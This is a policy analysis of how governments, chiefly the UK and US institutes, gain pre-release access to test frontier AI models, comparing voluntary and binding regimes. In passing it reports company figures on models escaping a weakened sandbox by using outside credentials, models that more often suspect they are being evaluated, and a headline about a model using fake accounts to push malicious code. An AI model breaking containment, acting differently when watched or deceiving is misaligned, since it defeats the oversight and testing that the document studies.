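Specialisation could also make the inequality in the joint exercises permanent. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, with the right to publish its results. This would let institutes such as Kenya's check the others' work, but it would also give more governments access to each model, which is what the companies complain about. Public models don't raise this conflict because anyone can use them. For unreleased models, a compromise would be to let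 visiting experts design and run tests inside the lead institute, so the developer wouldn't have to open a separate account for each country. The American and British institutes said in 2024 that they would explore staff exchanges with each other.

### What mutual recognition would take

Mutual recognition would address the objection most directly. One government would accept another's test results and not repeat the tests. Suppose Canada's institute had to decide whether to rely on an American test of a new model. It would need:

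- confirmation that the Americans tested the version Canadians will use, with the same safeguards
- enough detail about the method to judge how hard the testers tried
- the full results, including the ones that show how the model fails
- good reason to trust the testers' skill and independence
- authority to rely on a foreign report, and the option of running its own test if it has doubts

The technical conditions are the most advanced. OpenAI wants test reports to disclose which system the testers examined, what tools it had, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they used and how they checked the results. These details can change what readers conclude about a model. In the American hacking tests of 2024, for example, o1 scored much lower with one attempt at each challenge than with ten. A Canadian official who saw only one of the two scores could easily misjudge the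 model.

The network completed its first best practice document in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, generate and score answers, improve a model's performance during testing and keep logs (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). If institutes followed it, their results would be easier to compare. But the network, now called NAAIMES, wrote the guidance for third-party evaluators, with an emphasis on helping businesses and governments adopt AI (NAAIMES, 2026). The network does not require members to use the guidance or to accept results from those who do.

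Governments could use a common measure and still set their own pass marks. CSIS compares this with cars and aircraft, where governments can demand different levels of safety on the same scale. Canada could accept the American finding that a model solves half of a set of hacking tasks and still decide that this is too dangerous for a Canadian power company. Recognising only each other's test results would remove most of the duplicate work and leave the political judgement with each government.

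Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. At their first meeting, the members committed to sharing test results "as appropriate", which lets each government decide what to hold back. The Canadian institute has since argued for as much transparency as possible, but accepts that evaluators should withhold dangerous details such as biological test questions and new jailbreaks. Another government would often need those details to trust the result. The American review set up in 2026 adds to the secrecy, because its benchmark is classified and nobody has to publish the findings.

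Countries that already share intelligence could avoid part of the problem. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the United States is "very robust" and rests on the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Australia and Canada also belong to both the alliance and the network. A recognition agreement among these four countries seems more realistic than one among all ten members, though it would leave out France, Japan and the EU.

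The testers would need some outside check to be trusted. The Frontier Model Forum has called for a way to accredit qualified assessors, and Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills under which a regulator would accredit AI auditors. National accreditation could still become another barrier if each country insists on its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for example, expect some British infrastructure to need "sovereign assurance" from domestic firms. That may be wise for a power grid, but it means not accepting a foreign result.

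An international standard could give accreditors a shared set of requirements to check. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that institutes help write such standards and considers three possible groups: the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a group that adds China, and a globally inclusive one. A smaller group of allies would agree more easily, but a standard without China would be less useful to companies that sell Chinese models abroad and to the governments that have to judge those models.

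Governments' agreements so far fall well short of recognizing each other's test results. The American and British institutes followed their 2024 memorandum with joint tests, but each still ran its own tests instead of leaving them to the other. Britain also has partnerships with Canada and France. After the network met in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026) reported a "preliminary consensus" on good practice in automated testing. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting mentions comparable results as an aim but does not mention accepting another member's results in place of one's own. The members plan to work next on best practices for testing agents.

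NIST also wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Every member presumably advocates for its own country, but most of the leading developers are American, and the Commerce Department has told CAISI to guard them against burdensome foreign regulation. Other governments might therefore reasonably hesitate to let CAISI test the models on their behalf. The EU's AI Office could read an American or British report as evidence, but it would probably have to establish the facts for itself before it fined a developer or took a model off the market.

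## The White House request to test before Britain, September to October 2026

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, and most leading developers are American. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. The administration reportedly dropped the request in October. Much of what is known about both decisions comes from unnamed officials.

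### The model Britain did not receive

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic also said it was working with the American government to include more partners at home and abroad. It had used almost the same words in June, when the Commerce Department first let it restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations.

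About a week later the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI, although American testers had it. British officials told the newspaper they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. ITPro called this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, but Anthropic reportedly released Claude 3 in 2024 without giving the institute time to test it. The institute had since become a regular tester of Anthropic's models. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had examined Mythos and Fable before their launch, which few other organisations could do (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

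The Cabinet Office responded by pointing to the access Britain still had. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, made a similar argument in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1, but said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States did. He added that the institute's relationships with developers "enable us to test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

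De Zoete's argument is reasonable but incomplete. If two companies' models have similar abilities, the government can test one to learn roughly what attackers may soon be able to do with either. But that test doesn't show how well the other model's safeguards work or how it behaves when unobserved, and Mythos 5.1's behaviour was worth testing. Anthropic later ran several of its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for the later Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These are the company's own figures, which an outside tester could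 have checked.

Parliament was having trouble getting information from the institute. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

### The request and the American reason

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to hold back their newest models from UK AISI. A senior administration official said the United States wanted to review the models and make sure its own systems were secure before its partners received the models. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

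The official was unnamed, as was the British official who confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Because officials from both governments described the request, its existence is fairly well established. Its details are less clear, including when the White House made it and how long Britain was supposed to wait. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, so neither company has publicly confirmed receiving the request.

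ITPro linked the request to three models launched on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It described Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. ITPro relied on Politico's report, not on any statement by the companies or the institute, so only the case of Mythos 5.1 is confirmed.

There is a serious argument for an American review first. A model that can find unknown flaws in software endangers everyone who uses that software, and each additional organisation with access adds some risk of a leak. UK AISI had lost control of AI agents during a test earlier in the year. A government might reasonably want to repair its own networks before more people get the model.

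But American testers had received Mythos 5.1 by the time of the Financial Times report, so a wish to test first doesn't explain why Britain still lacked it in late September. The wish to secure American systems explains the delay better. It is also more worrying for Britain, because securing a country's computers, unlike a few weeks of testing, never really ends. The June order limits the government's exclusive access to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners, but nobody has publicly described a similar limit on Britain's wait.

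It is also unclear whether the policy applied to "every" new model in the same way. UK AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI had also submitted that model to the American review. Both could have happened under the policy if the Americans tested first and finished early enough, though Britain would then have had less time with Astra.

In their joint tests in 2024, the American and British governments worked at the same time. Under the White House's request, British testers would start only after the Americans finished, so the company would have to either delay its release or launch without a British test.

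### The British response and the October reversal

The British government avoided criticising Washington. In Business Standard's version of the Bloomberg report, officials played down the effect of the request, and the government said in a statement that the institute was still working closely with the American government, OpenAI and Anthropic. "These risks do not stop at national borders and no country can ..." it added.

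The news was badly timed for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York on 22 September. Burnham used the trip to present Britain as an "honest broker" on AI and to propose a leading international role for UK AISI. He also called for a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would again let American developers give Britain early access. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters relayed the report but got no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The article treated the change as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House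 reverses ban*, called the decision "a big win for the UK" but expected a new fight because Britain was preparing to push for international regulation.

The next day AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Gemini 4 Argon. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because Gemini belongs to Google and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. His other remarks give more support to the Telegraph's report. He told reporters that conversations with the Americans had made him "very confident" of future access, but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express). Ministers never confirmed that Britain had lost access to anything other than Mythos 5.1.

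The best evidence that access resumed came in November, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. UK AISI and two private evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, had tested the model underlying both before the release.

No public source confirms that the institute ever tested Mythos 5.1. By late October it had compared Mythos 5 with newer models and disagreed with Anthropic about why the newer ones behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but those newer models may not have included Mythos 5.1. A test of 5.1 would still help explain how the models changed, but it could no longer serve as an early warning. The successor arrived about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so even a temporary block had lasted for much of the time that 5.1 was Anthropic's newest model.

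The test of Mythos 5.2 only partly makes up for the missed test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being evaluated, which makes their behaviour outside a test harder to predict.

### How Anthropic came to choose

No law required Anthropic to give UK AISI the model. The company had signed a memorandum with the institute but could decline without penalty. The White House's request was not legally binding either.

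In practice, the United States had much more leverage over Anthropic than Britain did. Britain could do little more than complain. The US Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market in June and had kept the option of doing so again. Anthropic also needed the US government's goodwill to offer Mythos 5.1 to more customers. Anthropic has not explained its decision, but a company in its position would have needed a strong reason to side with Britain.

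The June order had already put Britain after the American government in the sequence of access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the American government previews a model before any other "trusted partner" gets it. If a foreign institute counts as a partner, Washington can decide whether Britain sees a model before its release, because it helps choose the partners.

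In September the White House made its own test a condition of Britain's, though the developer itself may have had no objection to a British test. This differs from Nick Clegg's worry, which was about too many governments demanding the same model.

The episode also affects what the institute can say in public. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. It already had to stay on good terms with the companies, and now it also has a reason to avoid offending the American government.

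### Whether a British law would have changed the outcome

Britain had no statute to invoke. Asked in July 2025 about giving the institute statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). That approach is sensible for a medical or banking product, but it does not help a government test a model before anyone in the country uses it.

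A law's effect would have depended first on which models it covered. The most obvious design would cover models offered in Britain, much as the EU's AI Act covers models on the European market. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so such a law would not have covered it.

A better design would cover the underlying model, whatever products the developer builds from it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and Fable is broadly available. A regulator could therefore demand access to the unprotected version as a condition of selling the protected one. If the 5.1 pair was built the same way, the rule would have covered Mythos 5.1 too. Parliament could go further and cover every advanced model from any developer that does business in Britain, including models sold only abroad.

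| What the British law covers | Does it reach Mythos 5.1? | If Washington only asks the company to wait | If Washington requires an export licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models offered in Britain | No | The company has no British duty to cite | No conflict, and no access |
| Any model sold in Britain in some version | Probably, through Fable 5.1 | The company can cite a legal duty | The company may have to break one country's law |
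| All advanced models of developers active in Britain | Yes | The company can cite a legal duty | The company may have to break one country's law |

A statute would have helped most in the case shown in the third column. In September the White House reportedly made a request, not an order. A company with a binding duty in Britain could have told American officials that it was not free to agree. They would then have had to drop the request or use a formal power, which a court could review. The existing American power has known weaknesses. For example, the Commerce Department has said in earlier opinions that remote use of software is not an export, and British testers normally use a model remotely without receiving a copy.

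A British statute would have been much less useful against a formal American order. The June letter applied even to foreigners inside the United States, as Mayer Brown explains, so British officials could not have avoided a similar order by testing the model in the company's California office. Anthropic would have had to choose between a British penalty and an American one, and it would almost certainly have obeyed the Americans, because its headquarters, most of its staff and its main regulator were in the United States.

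Neither closing the British market to the developer nor fining it would help if it still could not hand over the model. A well-designed law would probably excuse a company whose own government had forbidden access, or courts might excuse it. The US government could then defeat the law whenever it was willing to issue an order.

British law would have the most force over Google DeepMind because its headquarters are in London, and a court can act much more easily against managers and offices in its own country. But its parent company is American, and American export rules could restrict what it shares.

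Where the model is held matters as well as where the company is based. UK AISI usually works through an interface to the developer's computers, so the company can end its access at once. A copy of the weights on a British government computer would be harder to take back, but the developer would first have to send it there, which might require an American licence, and do the same for every new model.

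UK AISI regained access after talks between the two governments, without any new British law. A US agreement to let the institute test at the same time as American officials would address the problem more directly than a British statute. The agreement could set a maximum delay and require a reason for each exception. Unless Congress wrote the promise into American law, it would still depend on the administration that signed it to keep it.

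The other response is to depend less on American models. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reported in July that the June restrictions had intensified a debate over whether access to frontier AI is a matter of national resilience. The government has pointed to £1.6 billion of spending on British AI, with £500 million to invest in companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. This may give Britain more computing power and some useful firms, but it will not soon produce a replacement for the American models the institute needs to test.

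By the end of November Burnham was warning that AI might soon improve itself with little human involvement, and he wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage the risks. He still asked the companies to work with UK AISI and did not announce a power to compel them. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Any early warnings the institute gives those countries about American models will depend on Washington continuing to let Britain see those models.

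## The arguments for voluntary and for binding access, compared across the cases

Britain relies on developers to give it access to new models voluntarily, and so does the American government, at least officially. Of the five main arrangements in force in early December 2026, only the EU's and China's legally require developers to take part.

| Arrangement | Who may refuse | Timing | Depth | Power to block | Publication | Dependence on political favour |
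|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British agreements | Any developer | Before and after release | Queries, sometimes without safeguards | None | Selected findings | High: the companies can end access, and Washington can obstruct it |
| American testing agreements | Any developer | Before and after release | Queries, often without safeguards; classified tests allowed | None | Largely stopped since June 2026 | High: no statute protects the testing centre |
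| American framework of August 2026 | Any developer, at some commercial risk | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Not public | None in the order, but officials have used export controls | None required | High: the president can change the order |
| EU AI Act | No provider of a model on the EU market | Once the model is on the market | Up to the weights | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No test results so far | Lower: the powers are in law, but officials choose when to use them |
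| Chinese filing system | No provider of a covered public service | Before launch | Documents and trials of the service | Yes, in practice | Providers report to the regulator | High: the tests enforce state rules on content |

The voluntary arrangements have given testers access to models earlier than the EU's law can, while the EU's law allows deeper access than any government tester is known to have had. But the cases also differ in that the European Commission's powers were only four months old, China tests mainly for forbidden content, and the US government has leverage over American companies that no other government has.

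### The case for voluntary access

Under a voluntary arrangement, a government can start testing as soon as one company agrees. Britain was testing unreleased models by February 2024, nine months after the meeting at Downing Street. The American order of June 2026 gave officials until 1 August to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and they finished on time. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 but could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. These cases support the claim that voluntary access is faster well, but Britain's early start did not bring wide coverage, since only three of the first 16 models its institute tested are known to have reached it before launch.

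Supporters of voluntary access also argue that voluntary testing can change as quickly as the models do. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher joining the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and would miss a serious mistake along the way. A law that specified the tests in 2024 would probably have required the wrong ones.

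This is a good argument against writing test methods into a statute, but a weak one against compulsory access. A law can establish the right to test and leave the methods to officials, as the EU did when it settled the details of access in a separate regulation in 2026. Voluntary arrangements can also change for the worse. American officials did not have to amend any law when they stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

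So far, testers have received deeper access through cooperation, as the argument for voluntary access claims. Developers have given them access to models without safeguards, but refused to give Britain their model weights in 2023. The Commission can now demand weights, but it has not publicly tried, so nobody knows how much of that access it would get without resistance from developers.

Companies may also answer more frankly when access is voluntary. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, observe that voluntary measures let companies pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. A company has little reason to volunteer its weak points to an office that can fine it for them. It also wants its secrets protected, and the June order makes access subject to safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property, according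 to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

The European evidence on how frank companies are with a regulator is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's hacking incidents before the public knew, but the Commission learned of other cases from the press. The companies may have been wary of telling a regulator, or they may just not always have known what their agents had done.

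### The case for binding access

The simplest argument for a law is that it covers companies that would rather not take part. Voluntary access has gaps. Google gave Britain Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and Meta had no announced testing agreement with CAISI in May 2026.

A law also has gaps, because it covers only the models that fit its definitions. The EU's law probably doesn't cover a model that its developer has kept off the market. According to Broadband Breakfast, the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, that definition excludes a newly launched model, however dangerous, unless officials treat it as a version of an older system. Still, the public can see a bad definition and legislators can correct it, whereas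 a company may decline a voluntary test without anyone outside knowing.

Supporters of binding access also expect a law to survive a change of government. In the United States, however, Biden's compulsory testing rule ended when Trump rescinded the executive order behind it, while the voluntary memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in force. Whether a rule lasts therefore depends as much on the kind of legal instrument as on whether it is binding. A statute is much harder to undo than an executive order, but a government that disliked it could still cut the regulator's budget or decline to enforce it.

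The argument about rights of appeal is stronger. A good law restrains the regulator as well as the companies it regulates. The Commission must let a company reply before fining it, while Anthropic had no comparable chance to answer before it had to switch off two models in June.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three parts: an overseer must be able to see what a company does, make it justify its conduct, and impose consequences. The British institute can often see a model but cannot demand an explanation or punish anyone. The Commission can do all three on paper. In June the US Commerce Department imposed consequences on Anthropic without publicly justifying its decision, which raises the question of who holds the overseer to account.

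Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's system for AI medical devices as strong on accountability. The agency reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions and can recall a product. This shows that compulsory review can work well for some kinds of AI. But most of the roughly 1,250 devices the agency had authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI. Rost made all the ratings himself and cautions that he cannot tell from his six cases whether governance weakens because AI becomes more capable or because the institutions are badly designed.

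### How companies kept their promises to the White House

Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House, such as testing their models, protecting the weights and sharing information about risks with governments. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

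Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in four steps:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves.
2. They collected what each company had published about its conduct up to 31 December 2024.
3. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, which made 480 decisions. They agreed on 75.6%.
4. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on a final score.

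On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with governments, because of their 2024 memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute. The other 14 companies scored zero. This result is the most relevant to access, and it is damning on its face.

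But a zero means only that the researchers found insufficient evidence in the company's own publications. They did not use press reports, and the companies had never promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Google, for example, scored zero on sharing information with governments, although TIME reported that it had let the British institute test Gemini Ultra before launch. The study therefore probably understates what some companies did.

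Other scores are too high. The average score for watermarking and related methods of tracing AI-made content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got full marks.

The average score for the security of model weights is also inconsistent, at 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data-analysis company, which is scored zero in one place and 100% in another. Correcting this would change the overall average by less than one percentage point, and weight security is the worst or nearly the worst result either way.

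Even a perfect count could not show whether the promises changed anything, because a company might have tested its models anyway and the study has no comparison group of companies under a binding law. Wang and colleagues write that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory policies work better.

Since the end of 2024, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have signed agreements with CAISI, so at least four of the 16 would probably now get the point for sharing information with governments. Developers have also given testers access to more models without safeguards. But the public can see less of the American work than before because CAISI has largely stopped publishing.

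The researchers recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each kind of company and allow the public to check them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is more precise than earlier commitments. In December the signatories added further dates, agreeing to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee by the same day, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But outsiders won't be able to tell whether the controls work unless the auditors' reports are public.

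### An example with two companies

Competition can stop companies from testing even when they would all be better off if everyone tested. The following example uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose two companies, A and B, are about to launch similar models. Each would earn $100 million if they launched together and nothing went wrong. Testing costs a company $5 million and delays its launch by a month. If only one company tests, it loses $30 million in sales to the other. An untested model has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs both companies $200 million each, because customers and governments lose trust in the whole industry. Every untested model therefore has an expected cost of $20 million per company. Suppose also, for simplicity, that testing removes this risk.

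| Expected profit in $ million (A, B) | B tests | B does not test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 95, 95 | 45, 110 |
| A does not test | 110, 45 | 60, 60 |

Each company earns $95 million if both test and $60 million if neither does, so both want everyone to test. But each earns $15 million more by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so without an enforceable agreement, neither tests.

A law that required both to test would raise each company's profit by $35 million. A fine of more than $15 million would be enough to make them comply. One reason a company that wants to test would ask for regulation may be that its competitor would have to wait too.

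The same reasoning works with other numbers. If c is the cost of testing, s the sales lost by waiting alone, and h the expected harm that each untested model does to each company, then a mandate makes both companies better off than they would be on their own when

$$\frac{c}{2} < h < c + s$$

If h is below this range, testing costs the companies more than it saves them, though the public may still want the testing. If h is above the range, each company tests without being told to. In the example, the range runs from $2.5 million to $35 million, and h is $20 million.

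Now suppose B is a foreign company outside the law and does not test. The law requires A to test, which lowers its profit from $60 million to $45 million, while B's profit rises from $60 million to $110 million. The public still gains something, because one model is untested instead of two, but some of A's customers have moved to the untested model.

A government can partly solve this by applying the law to every model sold in its market, as the EU does. A foreign company that wants European customers then has to follow the same rules. The law still can't protect A from a rival that sells only in other countries.

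*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to bar countries without a certified system of regulation from importing the most advanced chips, so that their companies could not easily train competing models. The proposal assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous computing power, and it would need reliable enforcement. Existing controls give reason to doubt that enforcement would be reliable, as Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China.

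A shorter delay would also help. If waiting alone cost a company only $10 million in sales, A would earn $65 million by testing and $60 million by not testing, even if B refused to test. Both companies would then test without a law. This may help explain why voluntary testing has worked as well as it has. Institutes have usually tested models while the developer was preparing the launch, without delaying it, but this has often left testers with too little time.

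The sales lost to a foreign rival are probably small for now, since Chinese open models still trailed the best American ones in July 2026 and the short delay to GPT-5.6 did OpenAI no obvious harm. A longer delay or a closer rival would make the problem more serious.

The example also leaves out that companies launch models repeatedly, so A can test this time on the condition that B tests next time. OpenAI matched Anthropic's September pledge to host outside evaluators in roughly this way. Such cooperation gets harder as more companies join the market, because each has to trust all the others.

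### The threat of a law

Companies may cooperate voluntarily because they fear a strict law if they don't. Suppose a company would gain $15 million by skipping a test, but refusing it would raise the chance of a strict law by 10 percentage points, and that law would cost the company $200 million. Refusing then has an expected cost of $20 million, so the threat of the law is enough to make the company cooperate, even if the law never passes.

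The American agreements of May 2026, which CAISI announced amid reports of a possible mandate, fit this pattern. Google's late submission of Gemini 2.5 Pro may also fit, because it came as the British government was losing interest in its own bill, but one late submission is weak evidence.

If fear of a law sustains cooperation, the success of voluntary testing is a poor argument for giving up on legislation. Companies could become less helpful if a government promised never to legislate. Ministers can maintain the threat by having a bill ready, but companies will eventually stop believing it if the bill never advances.

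In the United States, the threat of legislation has grown but remains limited. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, doubts that a strong bill could survive a veto, but thinks narrower measures, such as compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, have a better chance. Companies therefore have more reason to fear a modest law than a licensing system.

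### Informal pressure

A threat of legislation at least leads to a public debate and a vote. Officials can also use powers they already have, and may then compel a company without giving it any of the protections a law would.

The events of June 2026 are the clearest example. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the warning that led to the restrictions on Anthropic came from Amazon. When the restrictions ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That sounds much like the licensing that Trump's order had disclaimed.

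Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote of the request to limit GPT-5.6, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. He did not object to extensive safety testing.

Altman is right to distinguish testing a model from choosing its customers. Testing produces evidence about the model, while choosing customers gives some businesses an advantage over others. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* points out that the order sets no criteria for that choice.

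The one advantage of informal pressure is speed. Officials restricted two models within days of their release, and no pending bill could have become law in that time. If the danger had been as serious as they believed, waiting for Congress would have been a mistake. An emergency order with a quick hearing, as in the FRONTIER Act, could be almost as fast and much fairer.

Some uses of existing law do include protections for companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). That would give the government binding access to information through a familiar procedure that companies can contest, but it would not give testers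 access to a model. Enforcement might also make some voluntary promises riskier to break, because a company that falsely told customers it had submitted a model for testing could be accused of deceiving them.

### A right of access without enough testers

A government with access to a model also needs people who can find what is wrong with it. Suppose, for illustration, that companies plan to release ten dangerous models. A skilled voluntary institute sees six of them and recognises the danger in half, so it catches three. A regulator with a mandate sees all ten, but its weaker testers recognise the danger in one out of five, so it catches two.

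The real institutes differ in roughly this way. The British one has no legal powers but has far more testers than the EU's AI Office. The office can bring in outside experts, but only from the same small pool that everyone else is hiring from.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing. American government researchers crash cars into walls, measure the effect on dummies, publish the results and set national standards. The comparison shows what a mature public testing body can do, but some recent models, unlike cars, behave differently because they are being tested. Rost argues that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem. He may be too pessimistic, since better methods for studying a model's internals could help. For now, a right to the weights is much less useful than it sounds if the office that holds it can't interpret them.

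A mandate could still help a regulator justify a larger budget and attract staff, who would know that companies could not cut off their access to models. But a government that passes the law before it hires those staff should expect poor results for the first few years.

### Combining a legal duty with outside evaluators

Several proposals combine compulsory testing with private expertise, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act does with its licensed evaluators. Today, developers can limit what private evaluators see or stop using them. A legal duty would remove that choice without requiring the government to hire hundreds of testers itself.

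Even with licensing, evaluators would have a reason to please the developers who hire them. An American law could charge developers a fee and have the regulator assign an evaluator to each model, much as the European Commission appoints the experts for its own tests.

Most private evaluators would still lack the clearances for the most secret subjects. The government-funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists favours could partly fill this gap.

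Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role is left for government testers if companies hire their own evaluators. One sensible answer is to divide the work by subject. Private evaluators could test whether a model deceives users or escapes its restrictions, and officials with security clearances could test its knowledge of weapons. The officials could also discourage careless work, at a modest cost, by repeating a random sample of the private tests.

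The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, combining a legal right of access with the close contact that made voluntary testing productive. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. It would also require the most from the government, which would need enough skilled people to place evaluators at every leading developer. Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to see things its way, so the government would need to rotate them regularly.

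A more modest law could set a minimum level of access and keep the existing agreements for anything beyond it. For example, it might guarantee testers four weeks before release with a version of each advanced model that has no safeguards, and leave joint research, deeper access and repeated tests to negotiation. A company could then no longer gain sales by being the only one to skip the test, and willing companies could still offer more. But companies might treat the minimum as all that was required of them and end the longer cooperation that exposed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent.
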